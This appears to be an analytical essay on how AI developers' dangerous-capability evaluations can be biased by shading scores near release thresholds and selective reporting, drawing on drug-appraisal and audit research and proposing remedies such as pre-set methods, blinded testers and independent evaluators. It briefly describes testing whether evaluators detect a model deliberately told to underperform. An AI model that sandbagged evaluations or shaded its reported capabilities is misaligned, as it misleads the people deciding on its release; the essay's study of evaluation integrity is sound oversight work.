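We can't rely on opposite errors to cancel, so somebody has to correct for them. A decision body that knows evaluations clear models too easily can trust clearances less, so that it isn't misled on average. But it can't recover the information that a distorted report left out, so it may have to hold back many safe models to avoid releasing dangerous ones. In experiments, many people discount biased information too little, even when they know how the bias arises. The committees that appraise drugs for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) often do depart from the company's figure, largely because an independent group reworks it for them.

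### What is a clearance worth?

Suppose that 30 of every 100 models a decision body considers have crossed a threshold. Honest tests clear 90% of the models below the threshold and wrongly clear 20% of those above it. That makes 63 correct clearances and 6 wrong ones, so a cleared model has a 6 in 69 chance of having crossed, or 8.7%. If shading raises the share of wrong clearances from 20% to 70%, there will be 21 of them, and the risk becomes 21 in 84, or 25%. In general,

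risk after a clearance = pq / (pq + (1 − p)r),

where p is the share of models that have crossed, q is the share of those that the tests clear anyway, and r is the share of the other models that the tests clear.

A body that doesn't know about the shading will still believe the risk is 8.7%. The table shows what happens to 100 models if the body releases a cleared model only when it believes the risk is 10% or less.

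| | Honest tests | Shading, body unaware | Shading, body aware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk the body believes a cleared model carries | 8.7% | 8.7% | 25% |
| Actual risk | 8.7% | 25% | 25% |
| Models released | 69 | 84 | 0 |
| Released models that have crossed | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| Safe models held back | 7 | 7 | 70 |

The aware body's belief is correct, since a quarter of the models that the tests cleared have crossed. But it can't tell which ones, so it refuses them all, including 63 safe models.

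A constant error would do less damage than shading. If every score were exactly six points too low and the body knew it, the body could add six points to each and recover the true scores. Shading destroys information because models with different true scores end up with the same report.

Slight shading is enough to make clearances useless to this body. The risk passes 10% once the tests clear more than about 23% of the models that have crossed, compared with 20% without shading. If the body can't tell which developers shade, it will refuse every clearance, including those of honest developers, once more than about 7% of the models come from developers that shade.

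The damage also depends on how dangerous the models looked beforehand. If only 10 in 100 models had crossed the threshold, a clearance from the same shaded tests would leave a risk of 8%, which the body could accept. A body could therefore use poor tests for years while models are far from the threshold, then find them unusable when models get close to it.

### Reports close to the threshold

A result just inside the threshold deserves more suspicion than one far inside, because a small distortion is easier to justify or hide than a large one and still gets the model released. In the earlier shading example, developers reported true scores from 50 to 70 as just under 50. If 100 models were spread evenly from 0 to 100, 21 would have reported scores between 49 and 50, and 20 of those would really be over the threshold. A body that saw such a score should conclude that the model was almost certainly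 over the threshold, but it could believe a report of 40.

In the Gujarat pollution audits, for example, about seven in ten of the particulate readings that auditors reported as just inside the limit should have been over it, assuming all their other particulate readings were accurate.

Distance from the threshold protects less against poor elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo's first results on exploiting software flaws would have put it far below almost any threshold, but with better scaffolding it was later able to exploit most of them.

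The body could respond to shading by demanding a bigger margin. Suppose it clears only models with reported scores below 30, and developers still find it worthwhile to shade by up to 20 points. They will report every true score from 30 to 50 as just under 30, and the body will clear exactly the models whose true scores are below 50. These decisions are correct, but only because every developer with a true score in that range shades. If a developer honestly reports 40, the body will refuse a safe model, which gives the developer a reason to shade next time.

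This correction also requires the body to know how much developers will shade scores. If release became worth four times as much to them, they would shade by up to 40 points, and the same rule would let through models with true scores as high as 70.

### Ten readers of one report

A larger committee doesn't help much if its members all read the same report. Suppose the errors in such reports have a standard deviation of 6 points, and each reader adds an unrelated error of their own with a standard deviation of 4. The error in the average judgement of n readers has a standard deviation of

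√(6² + 4²/n).

The typical error is 7.2 points with one reader and 6.1 with ten, and adding more readers cannot bring it below 6. With two people who each read a separate report, it would be 5.1 if the errors in the two reports were unrelated. But reports from two teams at one company that used the same tests and scaffolding would share much of their error.

Agreement within the committee can make this worse. The ten members' judgements would differ only by their own errors, so a statistician who used that spread to estimate the margin on their average would get about 1.3 points instead of 6.1. If a model's true score is 53 and the report puts it at 47, a single reader has a 77% chance of judging it to be under 50, and the average of ten readers' judgements has about a 99% chance of being under 50.

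Discussion may help more than averaging, since one member who notices that something is missing can tell the other nine. Whether anyone is likely to notice depends on how people read selected evidence, which economists have tested.

### Do people discount enough?

In theory, readers can correct for selective reporting by assuming the worst about anything a developer leaves out. Suppose five developers have models with danger scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and none has published its score. A reader who knows only the range would guess 30 for each, so the developers with 10 and 20 would gain by publishing. The average of the unpublished scores would then be 40, so the developer with 30 would publish too, followed by the one with 40. The developer with the worst score would gain nothing by publishing, but readers could infer its score from its silence.

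People in experiments are less suspicious than that. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders choose whether to reveal private information to receivers. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. In the example, if readers kept guessing 30, the developers with 40 and 50 could stay silent and look safer than they were.

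The senders also predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. This suggests that scepticism about missing results could encourage developers to include them, because they would expect readers to treat an omission as bad news. But if a developer expects readers to discount a number, it has a reason to skew that number further.

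Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested a harder kind of omission, in which participants knew exactly how the evidence had been selected. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number that fell on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting.

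In one round, people who had guessed "above" saw four of the six numbers: 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6, or 110. A comparison group saw the same four numbers, with 70s in place of the hidden ones, and gave an average estimate of 109.8. The people who had to work out the hidden numbers gave an average of 119.4, about halfway between 110 and the 130 they would have reached by ignoring the selection.

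That average combines very different responses. About 60% of participants in the main versions of the experiment were best described as either correcting fully or not correcting at all. A committee of such people might include some who had adjusted for missing results and others who hadn't thought of them, and its average judgement would be wrong by about half the original error.

People seem to have had difficulty mostly because they didn't think about the hidden numbers. When Enke added an on-screen note telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see, the neglect fell by about half. Making the visible numbers more complicated increased the neglect, even though the hidden ones were no harder to infer and people spent longer on the task. In another version, the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, so there was no selection to correct for, and many participants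 still averaged only the numbers they could see. A release report with dozens of test results requires much more calculation than six numbers, which leaves readers less attention for the tests that aren't in it.

The two experiments give different impressions of whether feedback helps. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to people without repeated feedback, but Enke's participants did no better after six practice estimates, even though they saw the true answer each time. Bodies that make AI release decisions rarely learn a model's true capability, so they may not be able to find out which result applies to them.

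*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally didn't discount biased advice as much as they should have, even when the advisers' conflicts of interest had been disclosed. Disclosure could also increase the bias. Advisers who had given a warning felt freer to exaggerate, and they had a strategic reason to do so because they expected listeners to discount their advice. Suppose an adviser inflates a figure by 10 points when the conflict is hidden and the listener takes it at face value. If disclosure leads the adviser to inflate it by 16 points and the listener to take off 4, the listener's error grows from 10 points to 12.

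*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined the two motives in further experiments and used them to explain when disclosure backfires. In an experiment reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020), advisers with reputations to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins and had a reason to talk up a particular jar. The paper concludes that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse even with reputations at stake, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

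Other experiments have found that disclosure works, especially with feedback, penalties or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these results wouldn't carry over to real life, because the experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Cain also co-wrote the 2005 and 2011 papers on the harm disclosure can do, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the objection fits AI evaluations well. Everybody on a developer's decision body knows that the company wants to release its models. But if the bias comes from sincere colleagues who each made a defensible choice, nobody is lying to the members, and they have no obvious way to tell how much to correct the estimate.

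### Drug appraisals with a second estimate

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments to pay for. Its committees face a version of the same problem, because the company that makes a drug also estimates whether it is good value. The estimate is a ratio:

cost per QALY = (C_new − C_old) / (E_new − E_old),

where C is the cost of a treatment and E is its benefit in QALYs, or quality-adjusted life years. One QALY is a year of life in full health. For most of NICE's history, a drug was usually acceptable if the ratio was no higher than £20,000 to £30,000, so the permitting side is below the threshold.

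In NICE's early appraisals, a university team often built its own model of the drug's value, and the committee saw the team's result alongside the drug company's. Miners, Garau and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, were able to compare the two in 27 of the first 62 appraisals. Across 54 paired comparisons, the companies' cost-effectiveness ratios were lower than the university teams', which made the drugs look like better value.

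*Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007) looked for the source of the gap in 32 appraisals, three of which had no measure of benefit.

| Part of the estimate | What would favour the company | How often the company's figure was higher | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of the new treatment | A lower figure | 9 of 32 | 0.010 |
| Cost of the old treatment | A higher figure | 14 of 32 | 0.298 |
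| Benefit of the new treatment | A higher figure | 13 of 29 | 0.355 |
| Benefit of the old treatment | A lower figure | 7 of 29 | 0.004 |

The companies weren't clearly more generous about the benefits of their own drugs. They estimated lower costs for them and smaller benefits for the alternatives. A committee that had checked only the headline claim about the new drug would have missed the problem. (AI trials of how much a model helps people allow a similar choice, since a stronger comparison group makes the model look less dangerous.)

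Small differences in these inputs can change the verdict. Suppose a new drug costs £40,000 and provides 5 QALYs, and the old one costs £8,000 and provides 4. The ratio is £32,000 per QALY gained, which is over the threshold. If the company estimates both its own drug's cost and the old drug's benefit 5% lower, the ratio falls to £30,000/1.2, or £25,000.

The gap between the two sources shows that they leaned in different directions, but not which was closer to the truth, because nobody knows a drug's true cost per QALY. The university teams could have been too pessimistic. Chauhan and colleagues tried to trace the gap to particular assumptions, such as drug prices or the rate at which a disease progresses, but gave up because the models were so different and often poorly reported. They pointed out that NICE's committees regularly have to trace such gaps to justify preferring one estimate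 over another.

NICE later introduced a faster process in which only the company submits a model. An independent academic group criticises the model and usually re-runs it with different assumptions. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) examined 100 of these appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 93 of them the group produced at least one new cost-effectiveness ratio, and the median number was seven. About a third of the groups' reports corrected errors, but 89% of the reports with new ratios changed assumptions that were matters of judgement.

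The committees used this work. They published a provisional decision for consultation in 81 appraisals. The table shows whose ratio they preferred in those decisions and in the final ones.

| Source of the committee's preferred ratio | Provisional decisions (81) | Final decisions (100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent group | 36% | 27% |
| Company | 11% | 23% |
| Both | 9% | 17% |
| No preferred ratio | 38% | 24% |
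| Unclear | 6% | 9% |

Companies claimed a ratio below £20,000 in 33 of the 81 appraisals. The committee's own preferred figure was also below £20,000 in nine of them. In 20 it decided that it had no preferred or plausible figure, much as the aware body in the earlier example refuses to rely on a clearance. But these 81 were the harder cases. The other 19 appraisals went straight to a final decision, and in 15 of those the company's figure was below £20,000.

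The independent group's original analyses clearly influenced 72% of the provisional recommendations that could be assessed, but only 47% of the final ones. Carroll and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra work that companies did after a provisional refusal, because the final decision was then based on that work. Only 14 of the 81 provisional decisions were even partly favourable, but NICE eventually recommended 72 of the 100 drugs for at least some patients.

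One appraisal shows that a second opinion can move an estimate a long way, and that the estimate can then move back. The maker of rivaroxaban, a drug to prevent strokes, claimed a ratio of £18,883 compared with warfarin. The independent group ran 21 further analyses and produced figures as high as £62,568, and the committee at first rejected the company's estimates. After more analysis, it settled on a range from £2,870 to £29,500 and approved the drug. The upper end was £500 below the threshold. That figure might be accurate, but one would also look for bias in an estimate so close to the threshold.

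Some later approvals reflected real improvements in a drug's value for money, not just better estimates of it. Companies offered a discount or similar scheme after the provisional decision in 23 appraisals, and this improved the recommendation in 15. By being sceptical, the committee sometimes got the NHS a better deal.

NICE's records also give a rough check on whether claims far inside a threshold deserve more trust. Carroll, Houten and colleagues (2017), in *What is the evidence from past National Institute of Health and Care*, looked at 171 appraisals from 2009 to 2016. In 26 of them, every main ratio the company submitted was below £10,000 or showed the drug to be both better and cheaper than the alternative. Committees recommended 19 of these 26 drugs after their first meeting. In the 28 appraisals where some of the company's ratios were above £10,000 and some below, committees gave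 only 13 drugs an unrestricted recommendation after the first meeting.

Seven of the 26 had difficulty winning approval. Four eventually won full approval, but almost all of their final ratios were between £10,000 and £30,000. NICE restricted the other three to fewer patients. The maker of aripiprazole had claimed a ratio of £6,200 for treating adolescents with schizophrenia, based on a comparison with olanzapine. The committee thought the drug should be compared with risperidone, which gave a ratio of over £30,000. Adding a few thousand pounds to the company's ratio to correct for optimism would not have caught this, because the company had compared aripiprazole with a different drug. The committee needed someone who knew the field and could redo the calculation.

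Reviewers who re-run a company's model still end up with some of its errors. If the model's structure is wrong, changing the assumptions one at a time may not reveal it, and the committee and the independent group will share the mistake. The older system used two separately built models, which made the review more independent but left committees with results that were hard to reconcile.

Committees seem to respond when the evidence is uncertain. *Do HTA agencies stick to their ICER thresholds*, a 2026 comparison of drug-appraisal agencies in Australia, Canada and England, found that acceptance rates fell for submissions with higher uncertainty, to between 22% and 72% depending on the agency. The wide range suggests that even professionals who make such decisions regularly have no agreed discount for uncertainty.

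### Decisions inside AI companies

Outsiders can study NICE because it publishes its reasoning. According to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, its committees routinely reported and justified the cost-effectiveness ratio they would accept in the year before NICE's range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026. They are often less open about the ratio they finally accept. It was confidential for the 25 recent appraisals in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, and readers could learn only roughly where it fell relative to the range.

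AI developers rarely publish minutes or dissents from their release decisions. To judge whether a decision body discounts the report enough, an outsider would need to know how likely the body thought it was that the model had crossed the threshold, both before and after reading the report, and whether the model had actually done so. Companies usually keep these estimates private, and possibly no one knows whether the model crossed the threshold.

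The published verdicts contain some indirect evidence of correction. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its biology threshold because it could no longer rule that out. A strict burden of proof works like a discount, without anyone having to estimate the bias first. But like the aware body's rule, it also counts against safe models whose developers tested them honestly. In the example, a body that tolerated a risk of only 5% would refuse even honest clearances.

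There is also evidence that decision-makers can discount results in the wrong direction. Anthropic suspected that a discussion would lower the worrying numbers in its staff survey on Claude Mythos Preview. It may have been right, but an organization that discounts worrying answers and accepts reassuring ones adds to the bias it should correct.

Readers may be unable to correct for a bias if they see only a summary. Anthropic's summary of the earlier survey on Claude Opus 4.6 left out the five worrying first answers, so someone who read nothing else would have had no reason to ask about the follow-up conversations. METR looked further and added its own evidence, which is closer to how a NICE committee works than to discounting a single report.

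Finally, a body has to want to correct the estimate. A NICE committee has a reason to, because accepting an inflated claim wastes the budget of the health service it advises. An AI company's leaders decide on releases that earn the company money, so they may discount the estimate too little, or discount it correctly and accept more risk. In the example, a body that knows about the bias but tolerates a 30% risk instead of 10% would release all 84 cleared models, knowing that about 21 of them had crossed the threshold.

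## Which arrangements reduce the bias, and at what cost?

Decision bodies correct only partly for a biased estimate, so keeping bias out of the estimate is safer. A developer can fix its methods before testing, which limits what staff can choose once they have seen a score. It can also weaken the motive to shade results by giving the work to people who don't gain from the release or by making the verdict matter less. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other fields. Outside evaluation of AI companies expanded in late 2026, but the companies still choose their evaluators and can remove evidence from the published reports.

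### Fixing the methods in advance

If a developer writes down its tests, number of runs, scoring and decision rule beforehand, its staff can't pick whichever version gives the result they want. This mainly addresses motivated judgement. If Anthropic had decided before its Opus 4.6 survey that four "likely" answers out of 16 would mean it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, the five it received would have settled the question. Anthropic could still have argued that the five respondents had misunderstood, but readers would have seen it depart from its own rule.

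A fixed rule can still be lenient. Anthropic's limit of 125% in the trial on acquiring a biological weapon was precise, but perhaps nobody could have reached it. Developers also test snapshots during training, so when they write the rule they usually have some idea how the finished model will score.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. For example, a developer would have to explain why a model that fails the test tasks couldn't succeed at the dangerous task by another route. If the experts found the defence inadequate, development would stop. Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for AI systems that act on their own, so a regulator that applied the proposal strictly might halt most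 advanced development. The paper is an argument about what developers would need to show to rule out a danger, and nobody has tested whether its proposal reduces bias.

Elicitation needs its own rule, because a fixed plan with a small budget will produce the same underestimate every time. A developer could commit to doubling the token budget until two doublings in a row each add less than one percentage point to the score. If it restarts the tests at each budget, about three-quarters of the total spending will go to confirming that the last two doublings add little. On AISI's hacking tasks the gains from doubling stayed roughly constant, so a developer might run out of money before the gains fell below the threshold. It should then report that it couldn't rule out the ability. The rule also tests only the effect of a larger token budget, so a better tool might still raise the score.

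Plans can be too rigid when someone discovers a better method late. For example, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the speed-up Opus 4.6 achieved on low-level code, taking it past the threshold that Anthropic equates with about 40 hours of expert work. A plan that named the standard scaffold would have put the official result below that threshold and excluded the better evidence.

Evaluators could let late improvements count toward a rule-in but require a fresh test before a late change can support a rule-out. This causes more false alarms, because some apparent improvements will be due to luck. Publishing the result from the original plan next to the new one would let readers judge how much the change mattered.

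### Hiding the threshold from the testers

Evaluators who don't know where a threshold is can't aim for a score just inside it. Without their score-conversion charts, for example, New York's teachers wouldn't have known which papers needed one more point.

Hiding the threshold doesn't remove the motive, since everybody knows that a lower danger score favours release. In the earlier shading example, release is worth 4 and shading a score by d points costs 0.01d². Suppose the evaluator knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely. Taking d points off a score in that range has a d/40 chance of moving it below the threshold, so the evaluator chooses the d that maximises

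4d/40 − 0.01d².

An evaluator who doesn't know that the threshold is 50 takes 5 points off nearly every score, and so wrongly clears only models with true scores from 50 to 55. One who knew the threshold would understate true scores as high as 70. Withholding the threshold also removes the cluster of reported scores below 50. The remaining error is nearly constant, so a decision body that knows its size can correct it.

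AI developers publish their main thresholds, so they can't fully hide them from the people who run and grade the tests. They could still withhold the working numbers, such as OpenAI's indicative scores. Hiding the release date is harder inside a company that is preparing a launch. Graders could instead mark answers from old and new models without being told which model wrote each one, although they might recognise a model's style.

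Blind testers may also elicit less of a model's capability if they don't know what danger they are testing for. Blinding fails if a manager who knows the threshold asks the team to recheck a score of 56 but never a score of 48.

### Separating the estimate from the gain

Score manipulation in New York disappeared after teachers from other schools took over the marking. These teachers still knew the pass marks, so having outsiders do the marking can work even when the threshold isn't hidden from them. In Gujarat, auditors also reported more accurately when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them.

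An AI company could have its evaluators report to the board instead of the managers responsible for the launch, and stop tying the evaluators' pay to release dates. But employees who own shares in the company gain from a successful release whichever team they belong to. The New York teachers also seem to have acted out of sympathy, and evaluators who work beside the people who built a model may feel similar sympathy for them. Moving evaluators further away could make it harder for them to get good work out of the model, because its builders often know best how to do that.

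A second team could make up for some of that loss if the company paid it for each dangerous ability it demonstrated that the first team had missed. This addresses both weak elicitation and one-sided checking. In Bova and colleagues' model, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a threshold 2 units below the true level, one team has a 37% chance of missing that the threshold has been crossed. Two independent teams would have a 14% chance of both missing it. If shared tools made the second team repeat the first team's result half the time, that chance would rise to 25%.

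NICE's independent groups offer some support, since their recalculations often changed committees' minds, though nobody rewarded them for finding higher costs. A reward could tempt a team to exaggerate or use leaked answers. Either is easier to catch than a false rule-out, because someone else can repeat the demonstration. A failure to find anything is harder to interpret, since the team may not have looked hard enough. The company could check by giving the team a model with a known hidden ability. For instance, OpenAI could tell Astra to underperform and see whether the team recovered its real score.

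### Publishing disagreement

Anthropic's summary reduced five worrying survey answers to none, and its readers couldn't reconstruct the lost information. Publishing dissent would let readers see such information. Anthropic did something close to this with its pilot report on the risk from misaligned models in summer 2025, releasing reviews by an internal team and by METR alongside its own conclusions.

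A lack of published dissent is reassuring only if people feel free to disagree. Suppose three members of a review team doubt a rule-out. If each independently has a 90% chance of putting the doubt in writing, the chance that the report contains no dissent is 0.1%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 20%, the chance of no dissent rises to 51%.

OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe the two men may not voice their doubts.

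### Safety margins

The margin between one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the critical level above it has to cover how much models could improve before the next assessment, how far the tests usually fall short, and noise:

margin = growth between tests + usual shortfall + 1.645σ,

where σ is the noise in one score and 1.645σ keeps the chance of a miss caused by noise alone at 5%. Suppose models improve by 2 points a month, the company tests every three months, weak elicitation hides 5 points, and σ is 4. The margin is then 6 + 5 + 6.6, or about 18 points. With a critical level of 50, the alert belongs at 32.

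A developer that wants to avoid alerts now has a reason to shade scores to just under 32, so scores bunch there instead of just under 50. The developer will probably shade by fewer points, because an alert leads only to a closer look. If avoiding an alert is worth 1 instead of 4, the developer shades true scores that are up to √(1/0.01) = 10 points above the alert, and reports everything from 32 to 42 as just under 32. None of those models has reached 50, but the shading has used up 10 of the 18 points meant to cover growth and poor testing.

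Lowering the alert threshold to 22 would restore the protection, because the amount of shading in this example depends on how much an alert burdens the developer, not on where the threshold is. But honest developers would then face a review for every model between 22 and 50.

Nobody knows how large the real margin should be. Barnett and Thiergart point out that no method exists for predicting the gap between an early sign of a dangerous ability and the ability itself, and that the two may appear together. More frequent testing reduces the growth in ability that a margin has to cover, but it doesn't help if a single new model crosses the whole margin.

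### Treating the model as having crossed

A company that can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can apply the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This reduces the motive for shading, because a favourable verdict then saves the company little. In the shading example, if the verdict saves only paperwork worth 0.25, the developer gains from shading only scores up to 5 points over the threshold, rather than up to 20.

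The protection then depends on the safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of the same name. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Even a small gap can greatly weaken the protection. If a classifier stops 95% of the dangerous requests it screens but never screens a tenth of them, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 14.5%.

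The policy also has drawbacks when the model is harmless. Safeguards block some legitimate biologists and security researchers, and staff have less reason to find out exactly what the model can do. They still need that information for the next threshold up, where stronger safeguards cost more and the company may have none ready. If crossing a threshold would mean not releasing the model at all, treating it as crossed "just in case" prevents release just as a finding that the model crossed it would, so the motive to shade the results is as strong as it was without the policy.

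### Outside evaluators after the September promises

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document in which they pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

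Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator by then. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work, though many details were still unsettled. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Meanwhile, METR had spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an older arrangement separate from the September promise. The table compares three of these arrangements.

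| Evaluator and company | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Scores of unreleased models, data on training, staff interviews | METR reached its own conclusions; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Faculty at Anthropic, announced in September | "Comparable to an employee's" | Not settled when announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four-month pilot from November | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, pre-approved staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

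OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

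The first assessments also cover how well models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them during training and internal use, so they may do little about bias in the tests used to rule out dangerous biology or hacking capabilities before a public release.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is much better than a silent omission because readers can treat the refusal as a warning.

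### What deeper access revealed

METR's work at Anthropic shows the value of seeing more than the public report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the doubling described in its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

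Shading would produce an estimate this close to the threshold on the permitting side, but we can't tell from a single number whether anyone shaded it. The omission of the doubt is better evidence of a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July.

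According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess for October was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. With a range that wide, METR couldn't have determined whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The verdict would depend on who had the burden of proof, and on the steps Anthropic plans to have taken by that point to protect its models from theft and monitor its own AI development.

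Outsiders can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

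His second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But readers have to trust METR about the very evidence the verdict depends on. Giving the unredacted report to another evaluator or a government body would help without making the report public.

METR's right to disclose redactions is an improvement on a veto. Anthropic still had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review of a different part of the same report. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

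The terms for newer evaluators were less settled. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both chief executives had endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

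### Who pays, and who can say no

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The two companies also run a joint business group, which they announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*), and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. If Accenture angered Anthropic, it could lose their joint business as well as the evaluation contract, much as a Gujarat auditor could lose a client.

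METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it receives free use of AI models. It acknowledges that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* also cites METR's disclosures that it works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Readers can take these ties into account, but the experiments on disclosure suggest that they may not do so enough.

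Dependence on access can affect a report even when nobody orders changes. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They had planned two days there but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

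That pressure will remain while companies can refuse the next evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants laws that require outside evaluations and set out how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluations for large developers but doesn't require them. Illinois and California have tried to use state law, Illinois with an audit law and California with an auditor registry. But a legal duty doesn't make an auditor independent, and Gujarat's audits were badly distorted even though they were compulsory. The important terms are who selects and pays the auditor, and whether anybody repeats the measurements.

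### Time, expertise and security

Evaluators' main shortage at present is time, and developers object that outside testing delays releases. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five working days with Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level and released it on 3 September, so a 20-day evaluation starting at the announcement would have ended around the release date. The evaluators would have had to start on an unfinished model and repeat some tests on the final one, but the delay could have been short.

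Expertise is harder to supply. NPR reports that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, and people with the right skills have often worked with the companies or know people there. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods could affect its assessments of both. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

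Every outsider with access to unreleased models or internal data is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

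Having evaluators work on the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft, since the data never leaves, but it also makes the evaluators easier to watch. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion is to have company employees observe embedded teams. This could show the company who speaks to the evaluators and what the evaluators are investigating.
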